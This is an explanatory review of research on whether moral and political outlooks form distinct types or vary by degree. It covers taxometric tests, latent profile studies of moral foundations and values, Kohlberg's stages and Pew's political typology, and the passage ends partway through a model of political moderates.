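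This evidence is suggestive but limited. Fundamentalism may divide people into types in societies where religious authority is strong and vary by degree elsewhere. Fundamentalists may also not all be of one kind. A latent class analysis of 152 Muslims surveyed in Cairo in 2013 found three subtypes of fundamentalism, one of them flexible and open-minded. But the sample was half the recommended minimum for a taxometric test, and latent class analysis assumes that types exist, so the number three deserves little weight.

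**Psychopathy** combines callousness and a lack of remorse with antisocial behaviour. Clinicians often assess it with a checklist scored out of 40. A score of 30 marks someone as close to the prototype of a psychopath. Harris, Rice and Quinsey reported in 1994 that psychopaths were a distinct class. Since then, 23 of 24 findings using simulated comparisons have fitted a dimension better than a type. In an analysis of checklist ratings of 4,865 offenders, both the components of psychopathy and their combination varied by degree. Someone who scores 31 therefore seems to differ only slightly in degree from someone who scores 29.

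**Callous-unemotional traits** are the emotional side of psychopathy in young people, such as a lack of guilt and little concern for others' feelings. They are probably the closest thing in this literature to a very low score on the care foundation. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual treats them as a category. Clinicians can add a label to a diagnosis of conduct disorder if the young person shows at least two of four features.

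Kliem, Krieg and colleagues (2021), in *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents*, looked for such a category among 3,878 ninth-grade pupils. The pupils rated statements about themselves from 0 ("not at all true") to 3 ("definitely true"), and the researchers grouped the statements in four different ways, each producing three or four indicators. The index values fit a dimension better than a category, both for the whole sample (0.285 to 0.316, depending on the grouping) and for boys and girls separately (0.248 to 0.376).

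The data fell slightly short of the usual requirements. The provisional callous group contained 313 pupils, or 8.1% of the sample, and differed from the other pupils by 1.16 to 1.24 standard deviations on average. The shortfall probably did not change the conclusion, because all four results were well below 0.45. Kliem and colleagues still call for further studies, especially of young people with conduct disorder, because a school survey includes few of the most severe cases.

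**Machiavellianism** is a readiness to manipulate other people for personal gain. Beller and Bosse (2017) tested it and found a dimension. According to *I'll teach you differences*, by Tran, Bertl and colleagues, the existing taxometric evidence favours dimensions for all three "Dark Triad" traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy).

**Prejudice** bears on how people treat outsiders, and **disgust** bears on the purity foundation. Denson, Iyer and Lickel (2010) tested whether racists are a distinct kind of person or whether people differ only in their degree of racism. Their results for openly expressed prejudice supported differences of degree. Olatunji and Broman-Fulks (2007) found that sensitivity to disgust is also dimensional, which counts against the existence of a large group of people who are immune to disgust, but not against a very rare one.

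Apart from fundamentalism, the traits most closely related to morality look dimensional. But many of them are vices or clinical problems, and most people's moral disagreements have little to do with how callous or manipulative they are.

### What the method can miss

The standard taxometric test compares two possibilities, that a population divides into one type and everyone else, or that people vary along one or more dimensions. It allows for differences of degree within the two groups, but it has no separate option for three or more types. Suppose a population consists of three types with low, middling and high scores on every measure. As a researcher moves up the sorted list in MAXCOV, the slices first mix the low and middling types, and later the middling and high types. The curve could then have two peaks, which neither set of simulations would reproduce.

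The index would still give a number between 0 and 1, because it measures only which simulation is closer. If the real curve lies 0.03 from the dimensional curve and 0.02 from the type curve, the index is 0.60. If the distances are 0.30 and 0.20, both models fit ten times worse, but the index is still 0.60. Readers therefore need to see the curves as well as the index.

The test can also miss very rare types. If one person in 200 has no moral response to disgust, a researcher would need about 10,000 people to expect 50 members of the type. Those 50 would still be only 0.5% of the sample, compared with the recommended 10%, and a smaller share than any normally tested in a CCFI profile. The index can detect types much smaller than the rest of the sample, but this one would be an extreme case.

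The method can also find types that exist only because of how researchers put the sample together. Suppose people within each of two countries differ only by degree, but the average person in one gives much more weight to loyalty and authority than the average person in the other. If a researcher combines surveys from both countries, the slices that contain equal numbers from each will still show the largest covariance, because the MAXCOV formula applies to nationality just as it applies to a hidden type. Simulated comparisons don't solve this problem, because the sample really does contain two groups, even though they are nationalities rather than moral types.

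Dropping people from the middle has a similar effect. A political scientist who keeps only strong liberals and strong conservatives, to study the contrast between them, is likely to find a gap where the moderates used to be. Haslam and colleagues checked whether either practice had distorted the literature as a whole. Samples that combined separate groups did not have a significantly higher index than other samples, and those that left out the middle had only a marginally higher one. The danger is probably greater in research on morality, where many samples come from campaign groups, religious communities or several countries at once.

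### How far the results extend to moral outlooks

No one appears to have published a taxometric test of moral values, authoritarianism or political ideology, let alone of whole moral outlooks. Any conclusion about whether these are types or dimensions therefore has to come from research on other traits.

For a single moral dimension, such as the weight people give to loyalty, the inference is fairly strong. Psychologists measure moral foundations with much the same kind of questionnaire as personality traits, and most of the normal differences between people that they have tested have turned out to be dimensions. If loyalty divided people into two kinds, it would be an unusual exception, so that claim would need strong evidence. The best default is therefore to treat Anna's 3.8 for loyalty as a position on a scale.

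The inference is weaker for whole outlooks, because an outlook combines many values. Care and loyalty could each vary smoothly across the population, so that a separate test of each would correctly find a dimension. But many people might still value care a great deal and loyalty very little, many others might have the opposite priorities, and few might fall between the two. Research on one trait at a time would not reveal this. Fundamentalism, the one trait that looked like a type, also comes closer to being a whole outlook than the other traits do.

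*On the structure of psychoeducational constructs* applied taxometric procedures to data from about 2,000 Greek secondary school pupils and 494 teachers. When the researchers used questions about one characteristic, such as pupils' belief in their own ability, the results favoured dimensions. When they pooled questions about several kinds of learning goal, or several aspects of teachers' readiness to teach science and technology, they judged the results ambiguous. The index for the pooled goals was about 0.37, which is dimensional by the usual standard, so the study is not evidence for types. But it suggests that clear results for the parts of an outlook may not hold for the whole outlook.

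Testing moral outlooks directly would be possible but awkward. A researcher could use the five foundation averages as indicators, which would easily meet the requirement for four or more values. But the supposed groups would also have to differ by 1.25 standard deviations on every foundation. Traditionalists and individualists might differ that much on authority or purity, but both probably care about harm and fairness, so scores on those two foundations would separate them poorly. Using only loyalty, authority and purity would make the groups easier to separate, but it would test whether traditionalists are a distinct type, which is a narrower question than whether moral outlooks in general come in types.

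### The dispute over four personality types

The best-known recent case for types in ordinary personality concerns combinations of traits. In *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types across four large data sets*, Gerlach, Farb and colleagues (2018) analysed questionnaires from more than 1.5 million people. The questionnaires measured the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

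The researchers first fitted a mixture of bell curves, which produced many more clusters than they thought were real. They then compared the data with randomized versions and kept only the clusters where people were more concentrated than chance would predict. Four remained, which they called average, reserved, self-centred and role model. Role models scored low on neuroticism and high on the other four traits.

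Freudenstein, Strauch and colleagues replied in 2019 with a critique titled *Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive*. The types may not be robust, meaning that other reasonable data or methods could produce different ones, and they may not be exhaustive, meaning that many people don't belong to any of them. The second objection matters even if the same four clusters turn up every time, because a typology that leaves out much of the population can't describe how people in general differ.

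Even robust clusters may not be types. Gerlach and colleagues showed that certain combinations of traits are more common than they would be if the traits were unrelated. But the clusters may just be crowded regions of a continuous space, so they are compatible with the taxometric evidence that individual traits vary by degree.

The same applies to Neumann et al. (2020), which studied traits closer to morality. It used latent profile analysis on two general population samples, totaling 36,788 people, and reported several distinct personality subtypes. One had a "dark" profile that included high Machiavellianism and narcissism, two traits that taxometric studies have found to be dimensional. These findings can both be right, because latent profile analysis can divide a continuum into groups. A large sample makes the description of each group more precise, but it doesn't show that the boundaries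 between them are real.

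## Moral profiles found by latent class studies

Most reported moral types come from two closely related methods. Latent class analysis sorts people by categorical answers, such as yes or no, and latent profile analysis sorts them by continuous scores, such as Anna's five averages. Both methods assume that types exist. *Guide to Latent Profile Analysis* (Ratchford, 2023) states the assumption that unobserved profiles generate people's answers. A researcher who reports three moral profiles has therefore found only that three is the best number by some criterion.

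### How the method sorts people

The researcher first chooses a number of types. The software then estimates how common each type is, its average score on each indicator, and how widely scores vary around those averages. In the usual latent profile model, scores within a type follow bell curves and are independent of one another. If type k makes up a share π<sub>k</sub> of the population, the probability density of a person's scores x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on is

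f(x) = Σ<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub> × N(x<sub>1</sub>; μ<sub>1k</sub>, σ<sub>1</sub>) × N(x<sub>2</sub>; μ<sub>2k</sub>, σ<sub>2</sub>) × …

where N is the height of a bell curve with the given average and standard deviation.

The software starts from rough guesses about the types and estimates the probability that each person belongs to each type. It then uses those probabilities as weights to recalculate the types' averages, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Different starting guesses can lead to different answers, so researchers run the procedure hundreds of times and keep the solution that fits best.

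A person's probability of belonging to a type is that type's term in the sum divided by the whole sum. Suppose the software finds two types. Individuators make up 60% of the population and average 3.0 on each of loyalty, authority and purity. High moralists make up the other 40% and average 4.2 on each. Within each type, every score has a standard deviation of 0.6. Anna scored 3.8 on loyalty, 3.5 on authority and 2.7 on purity.

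| Information used | Individuator | High moralist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% |
| Loyalty | 44% | 56% |
| Loyalty and authority | 52% | 48% |
| Loyalty, authority and purity | 96% | 4% |

Anna's loyalty score is weak evidence that she is a high moralist, and her low purity score determines her classification. But the 96% depends on the assumption that she must belong to one of the two types. If the population varied continuously, the software could report the same figure, which would then mean only that her scores lie well to one side of a dividing line.

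The researcher repeats the analysis with one type, two types, three and so on, and usually compares the results by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where lower is better. The BIC equals p × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L), where p is the number of quantities the model estimates, n is the number of people and L is the likelihood of the data under the model. Many researchers also report entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the model assigns most people to a type with near certainty. Researchers usually reject solutions with tiny groups or groups they can't interpret, so the choice also depends on their judgement.

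High entropy does not prove that types are real. *Profiling Ethical Sensitivity* sorted 514 students by how harshly they judged cheating, plagiarism and falsification. The three profiles were strict (68.1%), moderate (28.4%) and lenient (3.5%, or about 18 people), and the entropy was 0.94. But the labels describe three ranges on a single scale. The researchers found the profiles with a clustering algorithm and confirmed them with latent profile analysis. Both methods are designed to find groups, so their agreement is weak evidence that the groups exist.

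### Profiles of the moral foundations

The best-known moral typology came from an ordinary cluster analysis, which groups people with similar scores without a statistical model of types. In *Above and Below Left–Right*, Haidt, Graham and Joseph (2009) applied it to Americans who had filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire on a research website, and reported four clusters. Secular liberals valued care and fairness and gave little weight to loyalty, authority and purity. Social conservatives gave relatively more weight to those last three and less to care and fairness. The religious left scored fairly high on all five foundations, and libertarians scored fairly low. People who visit a website about morality are not a cross-section of Americans, so the cluster sizes are a poor guide to how common each profile is in the population.

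*Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation Predict Different Moral Signatures* (Milojev and colleagues, 2014) tested whether such patterns recur in a national sample of 3,635 New Zealanders. Its latent profile analysis produced four groups: high moralists (high on everything), individuators (high on care and fairness, lower on the rest), moderates (middling on everything) and neutrals (low on everything). *Beyond the Liberal–Conservative Binary* (Greenway, Jin and colleagues, 2019) found the same four groups among 313 Christian churchgoers.

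*Latent Profile Analysis of Moral Foundations* predicted that the types found earlier would reappear in 927 Canadians recruited online, but it reports three types: 185 high moralists, 476 individuators and 266 neutrals. The average probability that people belonged to the type they were assigned was 0.85, 0.83 and 0.76, respectively. Even if the three types are real, these averages suggest that the analysis put about 170 of the 927 people in the wrong one.

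The three-profile result is also less certain than it looks. The paper lists the BIC alongside a version adjusted for sample size, and the gap between the two depends only on the number of people and the number of parameters in the model. With 927 people, the gap is about 3.2 points per parameter. In the usual set-up, a model of five scores has 22 parameters with three profiles and 28 with four, so the gaps should be about 70 and 89. The paper's figures give the expected gaps for one and two profiles, but 89 for three and 70 for four, so the last two rows may have been swapped. If so, the BIC favours four profiles, as in New Zealand, and the paper's tentative suggestion that Canadians give more extreme answers is unnecessary.

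A recent Portuguese study by Costa and Moreira used cluster analysis on 425 adults, 301 of them women. The first participants recruited others, so the sample is not representative. Dolan (2025), in *Researchers uncover different hierarchies of moral concern among liberals and conservatives*, reports three groups: individuators (38%), high moralists (26%) and low moralists (20%), which leaves about 16% of the sample unaccounted for.

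| Sample | High on all five | High mainly on care and fairness | Middling on all five | Low on all five | Leaning towards loyalty, authority and purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US website visitors, 2009 | Religious left | Secular liberals | – | Libertarians | Social conservatives |
| New Zealanders, 2014 | High moralists | Individuators | Moderates | Neutrals | – |
| Churchgoers, 2019 | High moralists | Individuators | Moderates | Neutrals | – |
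| Canadians, 2025 | High moralists | Individuators | – | Neutrals | – |
| Portuguese, 2025 | High moralists | Individuators | – | Low moralists | – |

Three groups recur in all five samples, which is more consistent than many typologies and hard to explain by chance. But the studies all used versions of one questionnaire. If answers to it follow a similar continuous distribution everywhere, the software will tend to divide that distribution in similar places and produce similar groups.

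The Canadian correlations show how this could happen. Care and fairness correlate at 0.58, and the three binding foundations at 0.62 to 0.67, while correlations between the two sets are only 0.16 to 0.28. If this pattern reflects two bell-shaped dimensions, individualizing and binding, and no types, a researcher who split each dimension at its average would find about 30% of people high on both, 30% low on both, and 20% in each of the two mixed groups. Three of these groups would look much like the high moralists, the neutrals and the individuators.

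The fourth group would value loyalty, authority and purity while caring comparatively little about harm and fairness. A similar group appears in the 2009 clusters but not in the later studies, and two symmetrical dimensions don't explain why. Skewed ratings might explain it. Most people rate care highly, and if the few who don't also tend to rate everything else low, hardly anyone is left to form a separate group. Distinct types could also explain it, and these studies don't show which explanation is right.

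### High moralists, neutrals and the height of people's scores

High moralists score higher than neutrals on everything. This could reflect how much morality matters to them, or just how readily they choose high numbers on questionnaires. Zakharin and Bates needed a general factor, which they labelled "general/acquiescence", to describe answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire well. Acquiescence is the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content.

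One remedy is to subtract each person's average from all their scores, which researchers call centring or ipsatizing. Anna's average over the five foundations is 3.9, so her centred scores are +0.9 for care, +0.8 for fairness, −0.1 for loyalty, −0.4 for authority and −1.2 for purity. A neighbour who scored one point lower than Anna on every foundation would have the same centred scores.

Centring changes how the Canadian profiles relate to one another. The paper's table of averages leaves out purity, so this calculation uses the other four foundations.

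| Profile | | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High moralists | Raw | 5.40 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 3.89 |
| | Centred | +0.80 | +0.44 | −0.52 | −0.71 |
| Individuators | Raw | 5.24 | 4.89 | 3.25 | 3.02 |
| | Centred | +1.14 | +0.79 | −0.85 | −1.08 |
| Neutrals | Raw | 2.99 | 2.93 | 2.92 | 2.67 |
| | Centred | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.04 | −0.21 |

In the raw scores, high moralists and neutrals are at opposite extremes. After centring, the high moralists lie between the neutrals and the individuators, and the four foundations are in the same order in all three profiles. The profiles differ in how far care and fairness score above loyalty and authority, which a single scale could express. The average gap is 0.2 points for neutrals, 1.2 for high moralists and 1.9 for individuators.

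The profile averages for care imply a standard deviation of at least 1.04 across the whole sample, but the paper reports 0.58, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

Centring is partly responsible for the trade-offs that appear between values. Five centred scores always add up to zero, so a person who scores above their own average on one foundation must score below it on another. Even if the five raw scores were unrelated and equally variable, their centred versions would correlate with one another at −0.25. Centring also makes someone who rates everything 6 indistinguishable from someone who rates everything 2, which is a mistake if the first person really does care more.

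Evidence from outside the questionnaire can help show whether the height of people's scores reflects their moral outlook. In New Zealand, according to *The Effects of the Spatial Distribution of Moral Profiles in New Zealand*, high moralists are overrepresented in rural electorates, and individuators are more visible in urban ones. In Portugal, Dolan reports that high and low moralists both leaned to the political right and held similar economic views, but the low moralists were less religious and less attached to tradition. The height of the scores therefore seems to carry some information about outlook, at least on the right.

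Behaviour gives less support to the idea that high moralists simply care more about morality in general. Greenway and colleagues let participants donate part of their payment to charity. High moralists described themselves as more generous in their personal relationships than moderates did, but the four profiles did not differ in their total donations. The only difference in giving was that individuators donated more to a charity run by Muslims. With 313 people spread over four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, if high moralists did care more about morality, one would expect them to donate more.

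The forgiveness results are harder to interpret. In the Canadian study, high moralists averaged 3.98 out of 5 on emotional forgiveness, compared with 3.49 for individuators and 3.31 for neutrals. Participants also reported forgiveness by rating statements, so a tendency to choose high ratings could produce part of the gap. The researchers didn't test whether the three profiles predicted forgiveness better than the five original scores.

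Other studies also find profiles ordered from high to low. Shim and Cho (2022), in *Latent profile analysis of ethical consumers in the United States and Malaysia*, surveyed more than 1,000 people and found three profiles common to both countries: moral enthusiast, moral interested and moral indifferent. Each country also had one profile of its own, inclined to liberal ethics in the United States and "moral intuitionist" in Malaysia. The three shared profiles may be high, middle and low positions on one scale. The two country-specific profiles are better candidates for distinct outlooks, but neither replicated in the other country.

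The individuators are the strongest candidate for a distinct outlook among the moral foundations profiles, because their scores differ in their pattern across the foundations as well as in their overall level. Anna would probably be one of them. But these studies don't show a gap between people like her and everyone else.

### How many value types are there in Europe?

Schwartz's value questionnaire allows a larger test, because the European Social Survey gives a 21-item version to representative samples in many countries. Respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how much each person is like them.

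In *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* (2013), Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt analysed centred answers from 61,299 people in 33 countries and found six classes, each with members in every country. Their 2016 journal article, which has nearly the same title, reports five classes in 29 countries, with most countries likely to contain members of all five. Both versions cast doubt on the idea that each nation has its own kind of person.

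The largest of the six classes, with 38% of people, had the weakest preferences, which Magun and colleagues call surprising. A bell-shaped continuous distribution would produce this result, because most people would be close to its centre, where no value stands out much from the others.

They also argue that sorting people into classes is more realistic than studying one value at a time, because it captures whole patterns of priorities. Patterns matter because someone who values both tradition and equality may differ in important ways from someone who values only one. But a person's full set of scores also describes the pattern, and in more detail than a class label.

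Schmidt, Seddig and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Profile Analysis of Human Values*, tested how many groups the data contain. They used 41,293 people from a later round of the survey and tried every number of profiles from three to 20. The BIC improved with each added profile. Each one added a penalty of about 117 points, but the ninth still improved the BIC by 14,672 points and the twentieth by 5,693. A second version of the method used a different criterion, which also kept improving as profiles were added.

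The researchers chose eight on other grounds. One statistical test first failed to support an added profile at the ninth, though it supported an 11th and a 12th. A measure of how tight and well separated the clusters are was best at eight. The clusters' ability to predict attitudes and subjective opinions levelled off at eight or nine, and their ability to predict demographic characteristics levelled off at five. These are good reasons to find eight groups useful, but they don't show that Europe contains eight kinds of people. The BIC kept falling as profiles were added, which suggests that the model is using more and more small groups to approximate a smooth distribution.

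The profiles themselves point the same way. One group rated all values high and another rated all of them low. The other six formed three pairs, each with a strong and a moderate version of the same priorities:

- social focus, meaning concern for other people and for social order
- personal focus, meaning independence, pleasure and success
- growth, meaning openness to change and concern for others' welfare.

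Schmidt and colleagues noticed that with six or seven profiles or more, depending on the version of the method, some profiles were nearly identical except in their overall level and how strongly they varied. Dividing a continuous space into a grid would produce much the same pattern, with a few directions and two distances from the centre in each.

Studies disagree on the number of profiles partly because researchers differ in how they treat people who rate everything high or low. Schmidt and colleagues did not remove those differences, and they found fewer clusters when they tried centring the answers. Their model also did not allow values to correlate within a cluster. Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle tend to go together, so the software may have added clusters to account for correlations that a dimension could have explained.

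Researchers have sorted Europeans into four, five, six and eight groups based on their answers to the same 21 questions about values. *Whose Values Support European Institutions?* instead describes each person as a blend of a few extreme archetypes. People resembling each archetype live in every European Union member state. Describing people as blends keeps the archetypes as reference points without requiring anyone to belong wholly to one, and it suits data in which the largest group has the least pronounced priorities.

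### Utilitarians and deontologists

Some typologies of moral outlook come from philosophy rather than questionnaires. Utilitarians judge actions by their effect on everyone's well-being, counted equally. Deontologists believe that some actions, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would produce the best result. Psychologists often apply these labels to ordinary people after asking them about dilemmas such as whether to push one man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others.

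Kahane, Everett and colleagues argued in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018) that these dilemmas measure only half of utilitarianism. Some of the nine statements in their Oxford Utilitarianism Scale concern instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt someone for the greater good, such as by torturing an innocent person to prevent a bombing. The others concern impartial beneficence, the belief that people should make large sacrifices for strangers, such as donating a kidney.

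In the general public, the two sets of answers were only weakly related. People who scored high on impartial beneficence tended to feel more concern for others, whereas people who scored high on instrumental harm tended to feel less and to have more psychopathic traits. A person who would push the man in front of the trolley may therefore have no interest in giving away a kidney, and calling that person a utilitarian would wrongly suggest a commitment to strangers.

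"Deontologist" has a similar problem, because someone can reject harm in a dilemma for more than one reason. Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations in Moral Decision Making*, separated two inclinations by comparing dilemmas in which harm serves the greater good with dilemmas in which it doesn't. In their model, a person follows the utilitarian inclination with probability U. Otherwise, the person rejects harm on principle with probability D. This gives

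rejection when harm does not serve the greater good = U + (1 − U) × D

rejection when harm serves the greater good = (1 − U) × D

Suppose one person rejects harm in 90% of the first kind of dilemma and 40% of the second. Then U = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and D = 0.4 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Another person rejects harm in 50% of the first kind and 40% of the second, so U = 0.1 and D is about 0.44. Both inclinations are much stronger in the first person, but the classic dilemmas alone, where harm serves the greater good, would not show this, because both people accept harm in 60% of them. Conway and Gawronski found that D was associated with empathic concern and U with enjoyment of thinking hard.

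These findings rule out a simple division into two camps, because a person's score on one measure is a poor predictor of their score on the other. Types are still possible, because three types of people, such as ruthless calculators, self-sacrificing altruists and people who are neither, could in principle produce the Oxford scale's two factors. But unless a direct test supports such types, the default should be to describe ordinary people on two scales.

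Moral philosophers might be an exception. A committed utilitarian's theory connects sacrificing one person to save five with giving away a kidney, and gives them a reason to revise any judgement that doesn't fit. Learning such a theory could create a small but fairly distinct type, as a strict religious code might.

### Kohlberg's stages

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg made the most ambitious case for discreteness in morality. From the 1950s he asked boys and young men to discuss dilemmas, the most famous of which concerns Heinz, who can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Kohlberg cared less about whether they approved of the theft than about how they justified their answer. He described six stages of reasoning:

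1. avoiding punishment
2. serving one's own interests and making fair exchanges
3. being a good person in the eyes of others
4. upholding law and social order
5. respecting rights and agreements that a society could justify to its members
6. following universal principles.

Kohlberg claimed that each stage is an organized way of thinking and that people pass through the stages in order, without skipping any. These claims are more open to disproof than those of a latent profile study, because they predict how the same person will change.

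*A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues, 1983) tested Kohlberg's stages by interviewing 58 boys every three or four years for up to 20 years. None skipped a stage, and only about 4% of the comparisons between successive interviews showed a move backwards, which measurement error could explain. In the great majority of interviews, all of a participant's reasoning fell into a single stage or two neighbouring ones. An ordered sequence is compatible with gradual development, since a child also passes through every intermediate height while growing. The consistency within interviews is better evidence for stages, but participants often mixed two stages, so the boundaries are not sharp.

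Theo Dawson and her colleagues looked for gaps between levels of reasoning with the Rasch model, which places people and tasks on the same scale. A person of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − b)</sup>). Reasoning at a given level about a given dilemma counts as a task. If development is gradual, the difficulties should be spread fairly evenly along the scale. If it happens in stages, tasks at the same level should have similar difficulties, with a gap between each level and the next.

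If the tasks at one level have difficulties near 2 and those at the next have difficulties near 8, someone with an ability of 5 has a 95% chance of success on each lower-level task and a 5% chance on each higher-level one. That person therefore reasons at the lower level about almost every dilemma. A small increase in ability would change very little at this point, but if the person's ability were near 8, it would change their reasoning about many dilemmas at once.

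In *The Shape of Development* (2005), Dawson-Tunik, Commons and colleagues applied the model to scores for the complexity of moral reasoning in interviews with 747 people aged 5 to 86. They identified six levels, and people appeared to move between them in spurts separated by plateaus. This is much closer to evidence of discreteness than a set of latent profiles is, because a model of smooth growth gives no reason to expect that pattern.

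The scoring is the main reason for doubt. Raters assign reasoning to levels the theory has already defined, and a rater who has placed one answer at a certain level may be inclined to place the person's next answer there too. That would make people look more consistent than they are and widen the gaps. The Rasch scale is also continuous, so people may just cluster at certain points along it.

Moral reasoning appears to develop more gradually when measured with James Rest's Defining Issues Test, in which people rate and rank ready-made considerations. Rest and his colleagues found that most people draw on several kinds of reasoning at once and slowly change how much they rely on each, so the researchers gave up the idea of strict stages. Both results could be right, since people may come to recognize better arguments gradually but become able to construct them more suddenly.

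Even if the stages are real, they are not types of moral outlook in the full sense, because Kohlberg separated the structure of people's reasoning from its content. Two people at stage 4 can disagree about whether Heinz should steal the drug, one stressing the law against theft and the other the duties of marriage. Anna and a traditionalist could also be at the same stage. In practice, the separation is imperfect. Emler, Renwick and Malone (1983) found that conservative students could raise their scores on the Defining Issues Test by answering as a left-wing radical would, which suggests that the test's highest category partly reflects political views.

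Mark Wilson's 1989 saltus model (Latin for "leap") offers a sharper test. It assigns each person a stage and a position within it, and estimates how much the relative difficulty of tasks shifts when someone enters a new stage. If the shift is zero, the model reduces to the ordinary Rasch model, in which people differ only by degree. Raters would have to score each answer without seeing that person's other answers, to avoid building the gaps into the data.

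## Types of political outlook, and the dispute over moderates

Political scientists have argued for more than 60 years about how strongly ordinary people's views on different issues are correlated. In a 1964 essay, Philip Converse called the strength of these correlations "constraint". When constraint is strong, a voter's view on taxes is a good predictor of their view on abortion. Converse concluded that a single scale from liberal to conservative organized the views of only a small fraction of Americans. Many political questions are also moral ones, so the debate he started bears on whether moral outlooks are types or dimensions.

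*The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems* (Wattenberg 2019) argues that ideology now constrains a dramatically larger share of the American electorate than it did then. Even so, *Moderates* (Broockman and Lauderdale 2025) cites estimates that a single dimension explains only about 30% of the variation in the opinions people express, and about 25% of the variation that is stable over time. The rest could be noise, a second dimension, separate types, or views that individuals hold for reasons of their own.

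### Economic and social views

The obvious first step beyond a single liberal-conservative scale is to measure economic and social views separately. Economic questions concern taxes, regulation and welfare, while social questions concern issues like abortion and same-sex marriage. A libertarian is conservative on economic questions and liberal on social ones. A single scale would place libertarians near the middle, alongside people with moderate views on everything, but two scales separate them.

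Other researchers have used latent class analysis instead. Feldman and Johnston found six ideological types in a national US sample. A separate analysis of 745 people also produced six classes, whose members differed in the weight they gave to the moral foundations.

Sorting people into classes adds a claim about which combinations of economic and social views are common. But dividing a continuous plane of those views into six regions would probably also produce groups with different moral foundations. Classes would add more if people with the same economic and social scores but different classes also differed in something else, such as how much they cared about purity. A researcher could test this by predicting concern for purity from the two scores, then checking whether adding class membership improves the prediction.

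Grade-of-membership models are more flexible because they let each person be a blend of several ideologies. With two ideologies, everyone lies on a line between them, and with three, people lie inside a triangle whose corners are the pure ideologies. The models estimate these ideologies from the data, so they need not be left and right.

### Pew's nine political groups

The best-known public typology of American voters comes from Pew Research Center, a polling organization. Pew has published nine versions since 1987, and the newest divides adults into nine groups. "Leftward Progressives" and "Loyal Liberals" are firmly Democratic, "Faith First Conservatives" and the "No Apologies Right" are firmly Republican, and the other five have more mixed views. According to Pew's *About the Political Typology* (2026), the groups come from a November 2025 survey of 10,357 adults, with 30 questions on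 government, economics and culture.

The researchers grouped respondents by clustering around medoids. A medoid is the group member whose answers are closest overall to those of the other members. The software picks nine respondents as provisional medoids, assigns everyone else to the nearest one, and then swaps medoids until no swap brings people closer to theirs.

Some of the choices the researchers made before running the software pushed the groups apart. According to Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026), they increased the distance between the middle answer and the answers on either side for 12 questions with five possible answers. For example, they might have changed the values 1 to 5 into 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, so that moving from the middle to a mild opinion counted twice as much as moving from a mild opinion to a strong one.

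The researchers also ran the clustering only on registered voters and people who follow government at least some of the time. Less engaged people have less common combinations of views, and leaving them out sharpened the differences between groups. The researchers then assigned each less engaged person to the most similar group. Excluding these people from the clustering would be a serious flaw in a test of whether types exist, like dropping moderates from a taxometric sample. It is easier to defend if the aim is a readable description of the electorate.

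Pew Research Center's researchers looked for groups that were cohesive, distinct and large enough to analyse. They do not present these groups as natural kinds, and they acknowledge that the same data could produce different groupings depending on the algorithm, the coding of the answers and even the order of the respondents. But the groupings they tried shared many features, which suggests that some combinations of views are more common than others, even if the borders between groups are a matter of choice.

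Some people near the border between two types could have been given a different label. When a respondent skipped a question, the researchers filled in the gap ten times with plausible answers. If seven of the ten versions put the person among the Faith First Conservatives and three in the No Apologies Right, they picked one version at random, so the person had a 70% chance of being labeled a Faith First Conservative. Such cases were rare, but people who answered every question can also be close to a border. Morris Fiorina, a political scientist, told Straight Arrow's *Not red or blue* that people at the edges of a cluster might have landed in another if the survey had included a few different questions.

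Pew's online quiz assigns people to the group whose typical answers are closest to theirs, regardless of how much each person cares about each issue. Someone who cares most about opposing abortion may therefore be placed in a different group from others who feel the same way.

The groups also change between editions. Pew Research Center (2021) surveyed 10,221 adults and also divided the public into nine groups, but many people in today's No Apologies Right would have belonged to the "Populist Right" five years ago. The change could reflect new opinions, new questions or a different result from the clustering software, and comparing the labels does not show which.

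In *Latent Classes within the American Electorate*, Simmons and Simmons objected to the "ad hoc" clustering behind an earlier Pew typology and used latent class analysis instead. Their method can identify borderline cases, but like the earlier clustering, it assumes that groups exist.

The typology can still reveal differences that a left–right score would hide. In Pew Research Center's *How the political typology groups feel about the Republican and Democratic parties* (2026), 29% of the "Left-Out Left", a mostly Democratic group, think that neither party cares about people like them, compared with 11% of Loyal Liberals and 11% of the No Apologies Right, at the other end of the spectrum. Part of this contrast arises because Pew formed the groups using 30 questions, one of which asks whether people often wish they had more parties to choose from. A second scale, measuring dissatisfaction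 with the parties, might capture the difference just as well as the nine groups do.

### A model that mixes a dimension with types

Pew's researchers assumed that people fall into groups and then described those groups. In *Moderates*, Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) wanted to understand the many Americans who give a mix of liberal and conservative answers. They instead built a model that compares how well a dimension and each of two types explain each person's answers.

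People who give a mix of liberal and conservative answers could have centrist views. A centrist might oppose raising the federal minimum wage to $20 an hour, which is the conservative answer, and also oppose cutting it to $5, which is the liberal answer. But someone with strongly liberal views on some issues and strongly conservative views on others would also give a mix of answers, as would someone who clicked at random. A simple count of liberal and conservative answers cannot distinguish these three kinds of people.

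The model has a formula for each possibility. For person i and yes-or-no question j, the probability of a yes is

Downsian: Λ(β<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> − α<sub>j</sub>))

Conversian: λ<sub>j</sub>

Inattentive: 0.5

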